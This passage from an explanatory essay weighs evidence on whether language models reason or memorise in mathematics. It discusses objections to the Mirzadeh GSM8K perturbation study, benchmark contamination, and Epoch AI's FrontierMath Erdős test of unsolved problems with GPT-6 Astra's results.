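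One objection is that the variation in each model's score between the 50 tests, which struck Mirzadeh and colleagues, is not statistically surprising. The range was over 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and around 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. A model that gets 85% right has a standard error of 3.6 points on 100 questions, and its best and worst scores on 50 independent tests would typically be about 16 points apart. The range should be somewhat smaller for the real tests because they share their templates.

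Chance is a poor explanation for the higher scores on the originals. If each model were equally likely to do better on either kind, at least 21 of 25 would do better on the originals only about once in 2,200 trials. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if these are slightly easier than a typical new version, almost every model will do better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the numbers in a similar range, and they checked that the models' arithmetic remained accurate in that range.

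Another objection is that the drop varies too much between models to show a general limit. It was negligible for GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and larger for Gemma 2 and the Phi-3 models. If language models could only imitate, all of their scores should have dropped noticeably. The differences fit contamination better, since some developers' training data may have included more of GSM8K than others'. Mirzadeh and colleagues also mention contamination as a possible explanation.

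People also make more mistakes when numbers get awkward or a problem contains irrelevant details, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. To show that models fail differently from people, researchers would have to give people the same altered problems and compare the drops in accuracy. The effect of adding irrelevant statements is still the strongest evidence for Mirzadeh and colleagues, because a drop of 65% is far larger than one would expect from a person who understood the original problem.

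The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. A student who solves the ELEMENT problem by counting gaps probably learned that trick from a textbook, but most teachers would still call it reasoning. In practice, the important question is how much a problem can differ from those in the training data before a model fails. The altered problems of 2024 suggest that many models of that time could handle only limited differences.

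### Problems with no known solution

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) presented a test made up entirely of such problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 unsolved ones that he considered significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so a program can check the result. It can use an offline collection of mathematics papers but not the internet, and it gets 72 hours and a budget of $300 per problem.

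A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one statement by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another for $247. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Some of GPT-6 Astra's successes were repeatable. It solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three each. It solved none of the remaining 63 problems, despite making 172 attempts across most of them.

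A score of 3% understates what the models can do in mathematics, because they also have to write the proof in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. More results also came after September. OpenAI's October release covered 372 open problems, and First Proof's unpublished research problems also suggest that the models can do more than the score shows.

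These results rule out the simplest form of the memorisation argument for the leading models. GPT-6 Astra must have combined known facts and methods in a way that nobody had written down. It may well have taken the methods from its training data or the papers it could search, just as mathematicians usually draw on existing work. The results are therefore consistent with the idea that models build on reasoning steps they have seen, but they show that models can combine those steps into something new and important enough for Bloom's list.

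The test will also become contaminated once people publish and discuss the solutions. Epoch AI plans to deal with this by comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. Nobody can do this for MATH, because all its problems had published solutions before any model was tested on them.

Solving an open problem also doesn't show how a model got its score on MATH. GPT-6 Astra could recall the answer to a competition problem that it could also have solved. The difference hardly matters for a model that capable, but it matters a great deal for one like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached about 70% on MATH-500 after training in which coin tosses decided the rewards, and which could complete more than half of the problems from partial text. The best models' success on new mathematics isn't evidence that Qwen's score reflects reasoning, so testers have to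 give Qwen problems that are newer than its training data.
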